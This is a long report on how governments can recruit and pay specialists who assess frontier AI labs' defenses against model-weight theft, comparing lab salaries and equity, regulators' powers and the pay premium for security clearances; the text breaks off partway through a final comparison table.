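# Pay and hiring of government experts who judge AI labs' security

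## Who judges an AI lab's security, and what the job requires

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. The hardest thieves to stop are state attackers, which are hacking or espionage operations that a government runs or backs. They have large budgets, skilled staff and plenty of time.

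A security assessor judges whether a lab's defenses would withstand a given kind of attacker. Outsiders with no tie to the lab seldom do this work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests the companies run themselves or on vendors they choose. The US, the UK and the EU have each set up a body that examines frontier models, and lawmakers and companies have proposed giving outside assessors a larger role. A government that wants its own assessors has to compete for a small group of specialists with labs and defense contractors, which often pay much more.

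### What the assessor has to decide

An assessor must judge whether a lab could stop a well-resourced state attacker from stealing its model weights. No one can test this directly, because a foreign intelligence service would have to agree to stage the attack. The assessor has to reason from what such attackers can do, which routes they could take to the weights, and how many independent barriers block each route.

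Most of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), a US research organization, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and defines five security levels by the attacker that a system can stop. SL1 and SL2 deal with amateurs and opportunists, and SL3 with criminal syndicates and insiders. The top two levels are the ones that concern state attackers:

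- SL4 describes a system that can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, the kind of operation that the top nations can each carry out more than 100 times a year. The benchmark includes isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security.
- SL5 describes a system for which one could plausibly claim that it would thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The benchmark includes a completely isolated network, eight independent layers, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

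The wording weakens from "likely" to "plausibly" for stronger attackers, so even a lab that met every SL5 measure would have no guarantee of security. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about state attackers, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against them, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Two competent assessors could therefore inspect the same lab and reach opposite verdicts, so the job depends much more on judgment than on a checklist.

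Two documents have since updated the framework. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with lab security engineers and government specialists, published the first as a draft in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It also covers sabotage, while the 2024 report dealt only with theft. An assessor cannot yet use it as a complete test, because it is version 0.1 and concentrates on measures that labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to the methods and know-how behind the models. A spy can learn some of that know-how from one short conversation or a glance at a screen. The report lists 44 attack vectors and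 sets out five levels of its own.

### The skills, and how they differ from model testing

The work draws on four kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them:

- Offensive operations. RAND found eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, and noted that even some senior security experts do not know certain state tools or presume them impossible. Its SL4 benchmark asks for people who can find zero-days (flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about) and for testers with experience of intelligence agencies.
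- Insider threat. Attackers can bribe or blackmail staff, or place a candidate in a job. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, with verified interviews of the employee and of referees at the top two. An assessor has to judge whether such a process would catch a recruited agent.
- Hardware and data-center security. This covers tampering, compromised suppliers, and side channels, which leak secrets through things like radio emissions. It also takes detailed knowledge of AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out, for instance, that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.
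- AI infrastructure. Training, research and customer service all need some access to the weights. RAND's experts argued over whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and over whether limits on output speed would cripple legitimate use. Someone who has never run such systems will find it hard to tell a necessary access path from a careless one.

Testing what a model can do is a different job from assessing a lab's security. A model tester checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a bank. The tester needs access to the model, computing power and knowledge of the relevant danger, but doesn't need to see the lab's server rooms. The jobs do overlap. A more dangerous model needs stronger protection, so the tester's results help set the standard the assessor applies, and people who test a model's hacking ability often have offensive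 security skills that an assessor also needs. But a government body with many excellent model testers might still have nobody who could judge a data center's security.

### Clearances

Much of what is known about state attackers is secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an assessor who relies on published cases will underestimate the threat. An assessor needs a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, to read the secret material. The US has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, graded by the damage that disclosure would do. Access to information about intelligence sources and methods requires a further permission, for "sensitive compartmented information" (the SCI in "TS/SCI"), and some agencies add a polygraph test. In the UK, Security Check (SC)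 allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET, while Developed Vetting (DV), which includes a long personal interview, allows frequent unsupervised access to TOP SECRET. A lower UK level, the Counter-Terrorist Check, mainly covers people who work at sensitive sites or close to public figures. In both countries an employer has to sponsor the applicant, and the higher levels can take many months, so contractors pay extra for people who already hold a clearance.

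### Who has legal power over the labs

Of the three government bodies, only the EU's AI Office can compel a lab to do anything. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. For models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, the law requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends that protection throughout the model's lifecycle, so the duty can begin well before release.

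The Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, ask a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

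Those powers are broad on paper. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track what the Commission's evaluators do. The list covers access to the model and does not mention inspecting guards, locks or vetting files, but it is open-ended, and the legal duty does cover physical infrastructure. It is therefore somewhat unclear how far a security inspection could go.

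The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, but it must weigh their independence, including any contract with an AI developer in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The rule is sensible, but it can count against experts who recently worked for a lab, which is one of the best ways to learn how a lab's systems function. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the Office's responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller.

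Most large developers follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that they can use to show compliance. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that covers non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The security commitment does not name state attackers, but a lab that expects foreign intelligence services to target its weights must include them. A lab that claims not to expect them could set a lower goal, so the AI Office would need someone able to tell when that claim is wrong. Signatories must also report how their security measures meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report.

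The code requires less outside scrutiny of security than of models. Independent evaluators must test a model unless it resembles one already judged safe or the lab cannot find anyone qualified. Independent security reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the lab initially decides whether it is.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (called CAISI until 2026), test models by agreement with the labs. Neither is a regulator, and neither can fine a lab or demand to see its defenses. In January 2025 the UK government described its code on AI cyber security as voluntary and promised binding requirements for the handful of frontier companies, but no such law was in force in early December 2026. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US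 finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The federal government also has less precise tools, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department has imposed on Fable, an Anthropic model, over a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI criticized the episode as a scramble with ad hoc powers not designed for frontier AI, and called for legislation.

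### Proposals that would raise demand for assessors

Several proposals from 2026 would make voluntary testing mandatory. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Anthropic listed four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development. It did not list theft of model weights, so most of the new jobs would presumably go to model testers.

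The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closer to the assessor's work. It would require large developers to publish a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their models' weights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would also face audits by "independent verification organizations" that the Commerce Department's center licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

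Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab would see far more than visitors do, but they would also work alongside colleagues on lab pay, at a company well placed to hire them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received unenthusiastically outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House may resist.

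A legal mandate to evaluate AI models would still need people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the US center must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may release it anyway if the center misses its deadline. With too few staff, the center could miss deadlines, and developers could then release models before their evaluations were finished. The institute also questions the plan to build a new private industry of assessors, because with roughly five frontier labs to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent. At that scale a country would need a small group of very good assessors, and losing a few of them would weaken the team.

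### How to compare pay fairly

Salary alone understates the pay gap between a lab and a government. A fairer measure is total annual compensation before tax, which includes salary, bonus, shares and employer pension contributions. Suppose a lab offers a $300,000 salary, $15,000 a year in pension contributions and $800,000 in shares earned over four years, while an agency offers a $180,000 salary and $27,000 a year in pension contributions. The lab's salary is 1.7 times the agency's, but its total compensation is 2.5 times as high, at $515,000 against $207,000.

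Equity is the least certain part of that sum. The $800,000 is its value on the day of the grant. The lab's offer rises to $715,000 a year if the share price doubles and falls to $315,000 if the company fails. Employees of a private company may also have to wait to sell their shares. Government pensions are easy to undervalue because many promise an income for life, and a contribution figure is a poor measure of what that is worth. They can also be worth little to someone who leaves early. A US federal employee, for example, must serve five years to qualify for the basic pension.

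Tax matters most for Brussels, where EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. A gross salary there can look low beside a British or American one and still leave more to spend. Salaries are best converted at market exchange rates for a specialist who might move abroad, and by local purchasing power for one who will stay. Both salaries should come from the same year. A permanent civil service post, a fixed-term EU contract and a job at a fast-growing company carry different risks. There is no agreed way to put a money value on job security, so it is more honest to list those risks beside the total than to include them in it.

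## What frontier AI labs pay their security staff

Anthropic advertises most of its US security engineering posts at salaries between about $290,000 and $485,000, plus shares. Its pay is the best documented of any frontier lab's because it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts beforehand. Google DeepMind's staff costs are included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, and much of what is known about OpenAI comes from figures it gave investors.

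### Advertised salaries

Anthropic attached these annual salaries to security posts in the US in 2026:

- $300,000 to $405,000 for an application security engineer, whom Anthropic was seeking in April.
- $320,000 to $405,000 for an offensive security research engineer, a post that Anthropic (2026) advertised in March and April.
- $320,000 to $405,000 for a senior software security engineer, in a September advertisement on the jobs board of the venture capital firm Index Ventures.
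- $320,000 for someone to assess the vulnerabilities of the company's own platform, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security Engineering, Auditor* (2026). Of all these jobs, this one is probably closest to a government assessor's.
- $405,000 for a senior specialist to build up a new risk engineering function, according to *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*, from June.
- $405,000 to $485,000 in August for the post in Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer*. "Staff" here is a rank above senior.

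Ordinary posts pay somewhat less than this list suggests. *Security at Anthropic*, a tally by the recruitment site Zero G Talent, covers 19 postings. The median range is $290,000 to $345,000 for the 17 mid-level postings and $320,000 to $445,000 for the two staff-level ones.

Anthropic also pays well above the going rate. The job site Fast AI Jobs gives a median of $210,000 and a high of $405,000 across 126 advertised salaries for security engineers. The auditor's $320,000 is about 50% above that median. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not match Anthropic's ranges, and converting those ranges into pounds would probably overstate pay in London, where technology salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco. Anthropic does hire security staff in Europe. Zero G Talent lists a post for a security architect in London and one in Zürich for an engineer in threat intelligence, the study of who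 is attacking and how.

High salaries may not fill every post quickly. Anthropic first published its advertisement *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) on February 13 and was still updating it on August 21. Suitable people may be scarce even at this level of pay, but Anthropic is also growing fast and may be keeping one advertisement open to hire several people.

None of these figures includes shares. On its careers page, Anthropic gives the salary range separately from the total compensation package.

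### How shares turn into money

Equity is a large part of a lab employee's pay, but employees can turn it into cash only after several steps. Terms differ between companies, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The lab grants the shares. Most large technology companies use restricted stock units, each of which is a promise to hand over one share once certain conditions are met. The employer typically agrees a dollar value with the recruit and converts it into a fixed number of shares. At $83, the price at which Anthropic listed, a grant of $800,000 comes to about 9,640 shares. (Anthropic's employees also receive "Class E" stock, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public filing for the listing, this carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights.)

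2. The shares vest, which means that the employee earns them in instalments. Four years is the usual period, and many employers hand over nothing until the end of the first year. The example works out at 2,410 shares a year. Private companies often add a second condition, that the company must first list or be sold, so that staff do not owe income tax on shares they cannot sell.

3. The employee may get a chance to sell before the company lists. In a tender offer, investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price during a short window. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

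4. The company lists on a stock exchange, and anyone can buy the shares. Staff usually have to wait, because they have signed "lock-up" agreements not to sell for a time. The offering itself gave existing holders little chance to sell: in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they account for only about 24 million of the 825 million shares then on offer. The lock-up was unusually loose, however. As Kramer (2026), in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, points out, directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches of 303 to 353 million shares, some of them investors', come free on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and 1.7 billion more follow the annual results.

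5. An employee who leaves normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Someone who received the example grant and quit after 18 months would keep about 3,600 shares and give up about 6,000. At the price on the morning of December 4, those 6,000 shares were worth roughly $690,000.

The last step matters most to a regulator trying to recruit from a lab, because the sum a person forfeits by leaving grows with the share price. But the listing can also make recruiting easier, because people who can now sell their vested shares may feel rich enough to take a government salary, although joining a regulator may require them to sell.

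Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, its first day of trading, and closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The offering closed the next day at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the stock fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on November 30. On December 4 it reached $124.17 and fell back to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

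The 2,410 shares that vest each year in the example were worth $178,000 at that low and $299,000 at that high. Prices can also fall and stay down. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* warns of this with the case of Cerebras, a chip maker whose shares dropped sharply after its listing, so that staff who had held on to them lost money.

### Stock pay per employee

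Job advertisements do not give the size of the grant, so the usual substitute is an average: the company's total stock-based compensation divided by its headcount. Anthropic recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ward (2026), in *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*. It had about 5,300 employees, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, which relays Business Insider's reading of the amended filing. The sum is then:

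$1.07 billion ÷ 5,300 = about $202,000 per employee in the quarter, or $808,000 a year.

This is slightly too low if 5,300 is the headcount at the end of September, because Anthropic had fewer people for most of the quarter. Its workforce had grown fivefold since the end of 2024. At a steady rate of growth, it would have started the quarter with about 4,200 people and averaged about 4,750, which raises the result to roughly $900,000 a year.

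*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the total cost per employee, including salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, at $106,920 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

A typical security engineer's pay could be well below or well above that average, for three reasons. First, the average covers everyone from office staff to the most sought-after researchers. A few enormous grants can raise the mean far above the median, and security engineers probably hold few of the largest.

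Accounting rules can also cause the opposite error. A company generally records a stock unit at its value on the grant date and spreads that cost over the vesting period. If the share price then doubles, the employee's stock pay doubles but the recorded expense stays the same.

Ward reports that on September 30 Anthropic had yet to recognize $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units, or about $6.1 million per employee. Spread evenly over four years, that would be $1.5 million per employee a year, almost twice the third-quarter rate. Former staff may hold some of these units, and senior people probably hold a disproportionate share, so $6.1 million is not a good estimate for an ordinary engineer. But it suggests that $808,000 understates what the average employee stands to receive.

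OpenAI's average is harder to estimate because its 2024 headcount is uncertain. The Information reported that the company told investors its stock-based compensation had risen more than fivefold that year, to $4.4 billion, or 119 percent of its revenue. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, and was growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that reported staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic are sporadic and may be months old when they appear.

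Dividing $4.4 billion by OpenAI's late-2023 headcount of 770 gives $5.7 million each, which is certainly too high. An average of 1,500 employees over the year would give $2.9 million, and 2,000 would give $2.2 million. The result is above $1 million unless OpenAI averaged more than 4,400 employees in 2024, nearly six times its late-2023 headcount. OpenAI's average was therefore very probably above $1 million, but it has the same drawbacks as Anthropic's average as a guide to what a security engineer earns.

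### Pay since the 2025 contest with Meta

In 2025 Meta set out to hire leading AI researchers from its rivals, offering packages far larger than was usual in the industry. Kabir mentions one researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left Meta in September 2026, after a year. OpenAI signaled that it would raise pay for some employees in response, according to The Information. These packages are weak evidence of what security staff earn, because the labs were competing for a small number of people who could improve the models themselves. OpenAI's stock costs had also multiplied before that competition began.

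Anthropic's 2026 figures do not show a general rise in pay either. The top pay in its advertisements for non-staff security engineers was $405,000 in both the spring and September. Total personnel costs were $4.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. The third quarter accounted for $1.7 billion of that, only about 10 percent more than the average of about $1.55 billion for each of the first two quarters. Headcount almost certainly grew by more than 10 percent, so the cost per employee probably fell. This may be because new recruits received smaller grants than earlier ones, or because the first half included one-off costs.

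Existing staff have gained much more from the rising share price. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the listing price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. At $114.44 a share, the company would be worth about $2.1 trillion. Even after allowing for newly issued shares, a grant priced at the May valuation had roughly doubled in value by December 4.

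Anthropic could also afford to pay its security staff far more than it does. Its personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only about 15 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An extra $1 million a year for each of 100 security engineers would cost $100 million, or 0.3 percent of the $33.24 billion in revenue that Kabir reports for those nine months. Anthropic still made a small operating loss in the third quarter under standard accounting rules, but security salaries are too small to affect that result much. If a government raised its pay to compete for a particular specialist, Anthropic could easily raise its own offer.

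### When security staff earn seven figures

None of the security posts listed above offers a salary over $485,000, so the common claim that frontier labs pay "seven figures" (at least $1 million a year) is false for these posts if it refers to salary. Whether total compensation reaches $1 million depends on the size and date of the equity grant and on the share price.

The table gives the size of the four-year grant, valued at the $83 listing price, that would bring an Anthropic engineer's pay to $1 million a year. The calculation is based on equal vesting each year and excludes bonuses and pension contributions.

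| Salary | Grant needed if shares trade at $73.85 | At $83 | At $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320,000 | $3.06 million | $2.72 million | $1.97 million |
| $405,000 | $2.67 million | $2.38 million | $1.73 million |
| $485,000 | $2.32 million | $2.06 million | $1.49 million |

In the middle row, an engineer on $405,000 needs another $595,000 a year in shares to reach $1 million. At the listing price of $83, that takes 7,169 shares a year, or a four-year grant of $2.38 million. At $114.44, it takes 5,199 shares a year, and four years of those shares would have been worth $1.73 million at the listing price.

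Pay depends heavily on when an employee's equity was granted. To be earning $1 million a year at the December 4 price, someone on a $320,000 salary would have needed a grant of about $1.4 million if it was made in May at that month's valuation, or nearly $2 million if they joined at the listing.

The claim is therefore true of leading researchers, and of the average Anthropic employee if one counts everything the company spends on them. It is plausible for staff-level security engineers and for security staff who joined well before the listing. For a mid-level engineer hired in late 2026, the claim would require a grant of around $2 million or more, and nothing Anthropic has advertised shows that such engineers get one. A more cautious estimate for that engineer uses the $800,000 grant from the earlier example and a $320,000 salary. Total compensation is then $520,000 a year at the listing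 price and about $596,000 at the December 4 price.

### Recruits from intelligence and cyber agencies

Labs have good reason to hire from the agencies that know state attackers best. These include the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, its British counterpart GCHQ, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks in the US. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for intelligence experience that is hard to get outside such agencies. Labs would also have good reason to hire from UK AISI, whose staff already test their models.

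There is little public evidence that labs hire security experts from government on any scale. The best-known case is Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, who joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. But a board seat is an oversight role, so his appointment is weak evidence of how OpenAI fills its engineering posts.

Anthropic's choice of locations is weaker evidence. In August 2026, its *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) listed Washington, DC as one of four possible sites for an on-site post. The Washington area has one of the world's largest concentrations of people with security clearances and experience of government cyber work, so a lab with security jobs there is well placed to recruit them. But Anthropic may equally have wanted someone to protect its Washington office.

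The advertised salaries are a much more reliable guide to what a lab could offer an intelligence agency's specialists than to how many have accepted. Labs do not publish their staff's previous employers, and agencies rarely say where departing staff go.

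## What a security clearance adds to contractor pay

Defense contractors compete with governments for security specialists, and they pay extra for people who already hold a clearance. The only estimate that compares people in similar jobs dates from 2010 and puts this clearance premium at 5 to 6 percent for Top Secret. Other published figures are much higher, mainly because they compare people who differ in more than their clearance.

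### Why a clearance earns money

Only a federal agency or an approved contractor can sponsor a clearance application (USFCR, *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, 2026), so a specialist who has only worked for ordinary companies can't get a clearance in advance to become more employable.

A contractor that hires someone without a clearance has to wait for the government to decide whether to grant one. Many government contracts pay for hours worked, and the contractor can bill classified hours only for staff with the required clearance, so the recruit brings in nothing from that work until the clearance arrives. The contractor doesn't pay for the investigation, according to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, so its main cost is the delay.

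Hiring someone with a clearance shortens the wait but doesn't always end it, because the new agency must first decide whether to accept a clearance that another agency granted. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, surveyed 31 agencies, and 28 said their computer systems sometimes lacked the information needed to make that decision.

According to Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, about 3.7 million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2023, and 1.26 million of them held Top Secret clearances. Contractors still struggle to find people who have both a clearance and a scarce technical skill.

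The premium also depends on doing government work. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found that 12 percent of federal technology job postings in 2019 mentioned a Top Secret clearance, compared with 1.6 percent at technology companies. A frontier lab may pay a lot for someone's experience at an intelligence agency, but it has much less reason than a contractor to pay for the clearance.

### How long Top Secret takes

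A first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to the latest figures from 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared staff, breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 days of investigation and 126 days of adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

Several lower figures are also in use, but most of them measure something different. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most background investigations, used to average only the fastest 90 percent of cases. By that method, a contractor's Top Secret clearance took an average of 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The new average of 243 days includes the slowest cases, so the increase may not mean that the process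 has slowed.

The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives a government-wide average of 205 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases in the same quarter. This average is a poor guide for contractors because it includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The difference is wider for Secret clearances, at 92 days against 156. The council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an even lower figure, 57 days in early 2026, but it covers only the investigation. The government's target for Top Secret is 75 days.

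At the $142,823 a year that cleared IT security staff earn on average, a contractor would spend about $95,000 on a recruit during an eight-month wait for a clearance, or roughly $24,000 a year if the recruit then stayed for four years. This is close to the worst case, because many employers postpone the start date or find unclassified work for the recruit in the meantime. But it explains why a contractor might pay thousands of dollars more for someone who can start at once.

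### What cleared staff earn

The $142,823 comes from *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), the newest edition of an annual survey. ClearanceJobs ran it online from September 9 to December 31, 2025, and invited people through its home page and other messages. It kept 11,533 of the 27,963 participants, leaving out people without a clearance or a job, students, active-duty military, duplicate or incomplete answers, and anyone who reported less than $18,000 or more than $400,000. Those remaining earned an average of $126,125 in total compensation, 6 percent more than a year earlier.

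| Clearance or polygraph | Average total compensation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department Secret | $107,439 | 31% |
| Defense Department Top Secret | $126,839 | 14% |
| Defense Department TS/SCI | $139,261 | 34% |
| Intelligence agency (CIA, FBI, NSA) | $165,063 | 7% |
| No current polygraph | $118,680 | 75% |
| Counterintelligence polygraph | $148,128 | 14% |
| Lifestyle or full-scope polygraph | $149,875 | 11% |

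A counterintelligence polygraph focuses on spying, sabotage and foreign contacts. A lifestyle polygraph covers personal conduct such as drug use and crime, and a full-scope polygraph covers both. Contractors who have taken the more intrusive tests earn only about $1,700 more than those who have taken the counterintelligence test alone.

IT security staff earned an average of $142,823, software staff $155,223 and systems engineers $159,327. Across IT, average pay rose from $82,753 for people with less than two years' experience to $147,300 for those with more than ten. Managers averaged $168,028, about half the $320,000 salary that Anthropic advertised for a security auditor.

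Contractors reported average total compensation of $129,264 and government employees $124,404, a difference of about 4 percent. That is surprisingly small given contracting's reputation for paying better than public service. The figures cover all occupations, however, and the difference could be much larger for the best cyber specialists. Respondents also estimated their own compensation, and government employees may well have left out much of the value of their pensions.

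People chose whether to take part in the survey, nobody checked their answers against payrolls, and the $400,000 limit removes the highest earners. ClearanceJobs also sells recruitment services and benefits if employers think cleared staff are valuable. The lack of a proper comparison group of people who never held a clearance is the most serious problem for measuring the premium.

### Why the averages overstate the premium

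TS/SCI holders in the survey earned $31,822 (30 percent) more than Secret holders. The two groups probably differ in other ways that affect pay, so the gap does not isolate the value of the higher clearance.

Pay differences between clearance levels may partly reflect experience. Respondents with more than ten years' experience earned an average of $132,805, compared with $73,213 for those with less than two, and people tend to gain higher clearances as their careers advance. ClearanceJobs' *Why a Top Secret Clearance Can Boost Your Salary Big Time* (2024) reports that TS/SCI holders earned over $30,000 more than Secret holders overall, but only about $12,000 more among people in their first two years. The gap is smaller for that group partly because salaries are lower at the start of a career.

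Location also affects pay. Respondents in Washington, Maryland and Virginia averaged $138,473, about $20,000 more than those elsewhere. The NSA and CIA have their headquarters there, so jobs that need the highest clearances cluster in a region where employers pay more anyway. Occupation has an even larger effect, with cleared logistics staff earning $96,091 and systems engineers $159,327.

ClearanceJobs also reports that respondents who had left cleared work for other jobs earned only $98,054 on average, and treats this as evidence of what a clearance is worth. But some of them may have changed occupation, moved to a cheaper area or lost their jobs. Isolating the effect of the clearance would require comparing the same people's pay before and after they left, in similar work. ClearanceJobs was more cautious in *The Elusive but Definite Monetary Value of a Security Clearance* (2018), which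 called it virtually impossible to give a clearance a specific value.

### Estimates that adjust for the differences

Federal wage data does not separate cleared workers from others, as *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026) notes, so there is no official estimate of the pay premium. The nearest substitute is a 2010 survey by an association of human resources managers in the Washington area. PSC, a trade group for government contractors, reports the results in *Top Secret Contractor (and Other Government Contractor) Compensation Facts EXPOSED!* (2010). Top Secret holders earned on average 5 to 6 percent more than uncleared employees with similar job titles, and those in special access programs, which have extra secrecy rules, earned 6 to 8 percent more. The premium was almost 25 percent in some Top Secret positions.

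Comparing people with the same job title in one region removes much of the difference in occupation and location. They can still differ in experience, so even 5 to 6 percent may be too high for 2010. It could also be too low for 2026, because demand for cyber specialists has grown greatly. The estimate is weak, but it is a better guide to an ordinary Top Secret job than the 30 percent gap between survey averages.

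Two RAND studies make more careful adjustments when comparing cyber pay, but neither estimates the value of a clearance. *DoD Cyber Excepted Service Labor Market Analysis* (Knapp, Beaghley and colleagues, 2021) compares the Defense Department's civilian cyber staff with private-sector workers in seven roles, using regression to estimate what people with the same characteristics earn in each sector. In the Washington area, the government paid about $6,000 to $17,000 more at hiring in every role. By mid-career, the private sector paid more in six of the seven. The gap was about $3,000 in four defensive roles, $12,000 for software developers and $20,000 for cyber operators, and the two larger gaps persisted through 30 years of experience.

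The operators are the most relevant group for a government that wants people who understand attacks. An agency that compared its salaries only with average cyber pay could conclude that they were nearly competitive and still lose its staff with offensive experience.

In the other study, *Retaining the Army's Cyber Expertise*, Wenger, O'Connell and Lytell found that civilian information security analysts had median earnings of about $87,000 in 2015 dollars. Among analysts who resembled enlisted soldiers, aged 20 to 34 and without a four-year degree, the median was about $60,000, close to military pay. Much of the apparent gain from leaving the Army therefore came from comparing young soldiers with older graduates. Surveys of cleared workers' pay are open to the same error.

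### One specialist in three jobs

Best Military Resume's *Cybersecurity Veteran Salary 2026* quotes a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of $124,910 for the median pay of US information security analysts in May 2024. We use this as a rough estimate of what a mid-career analyst who defends networks could earn in a private job that needs no clearance. It is only rough because the median covers the whole occupation, including people with clearances.

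In a government job, the analyst would earn about $122,000, based on Knapp and colleagues' mid-career difference of $3,000. A contractor that paid a 5 to 6 percent premium for a Top Secret clearance would offer $131,000 to $132,000. The last column of the table adds employer pension contributions, assumed to be 15 percent of salary in government and 5 percent in the private jobs.

| Job | Salary | Salary and pension contributions |
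|---|---|---|
| Government employee | $122,000 | $140,000 |
| Private employee without a clearance | $125,000 | $131,000 |
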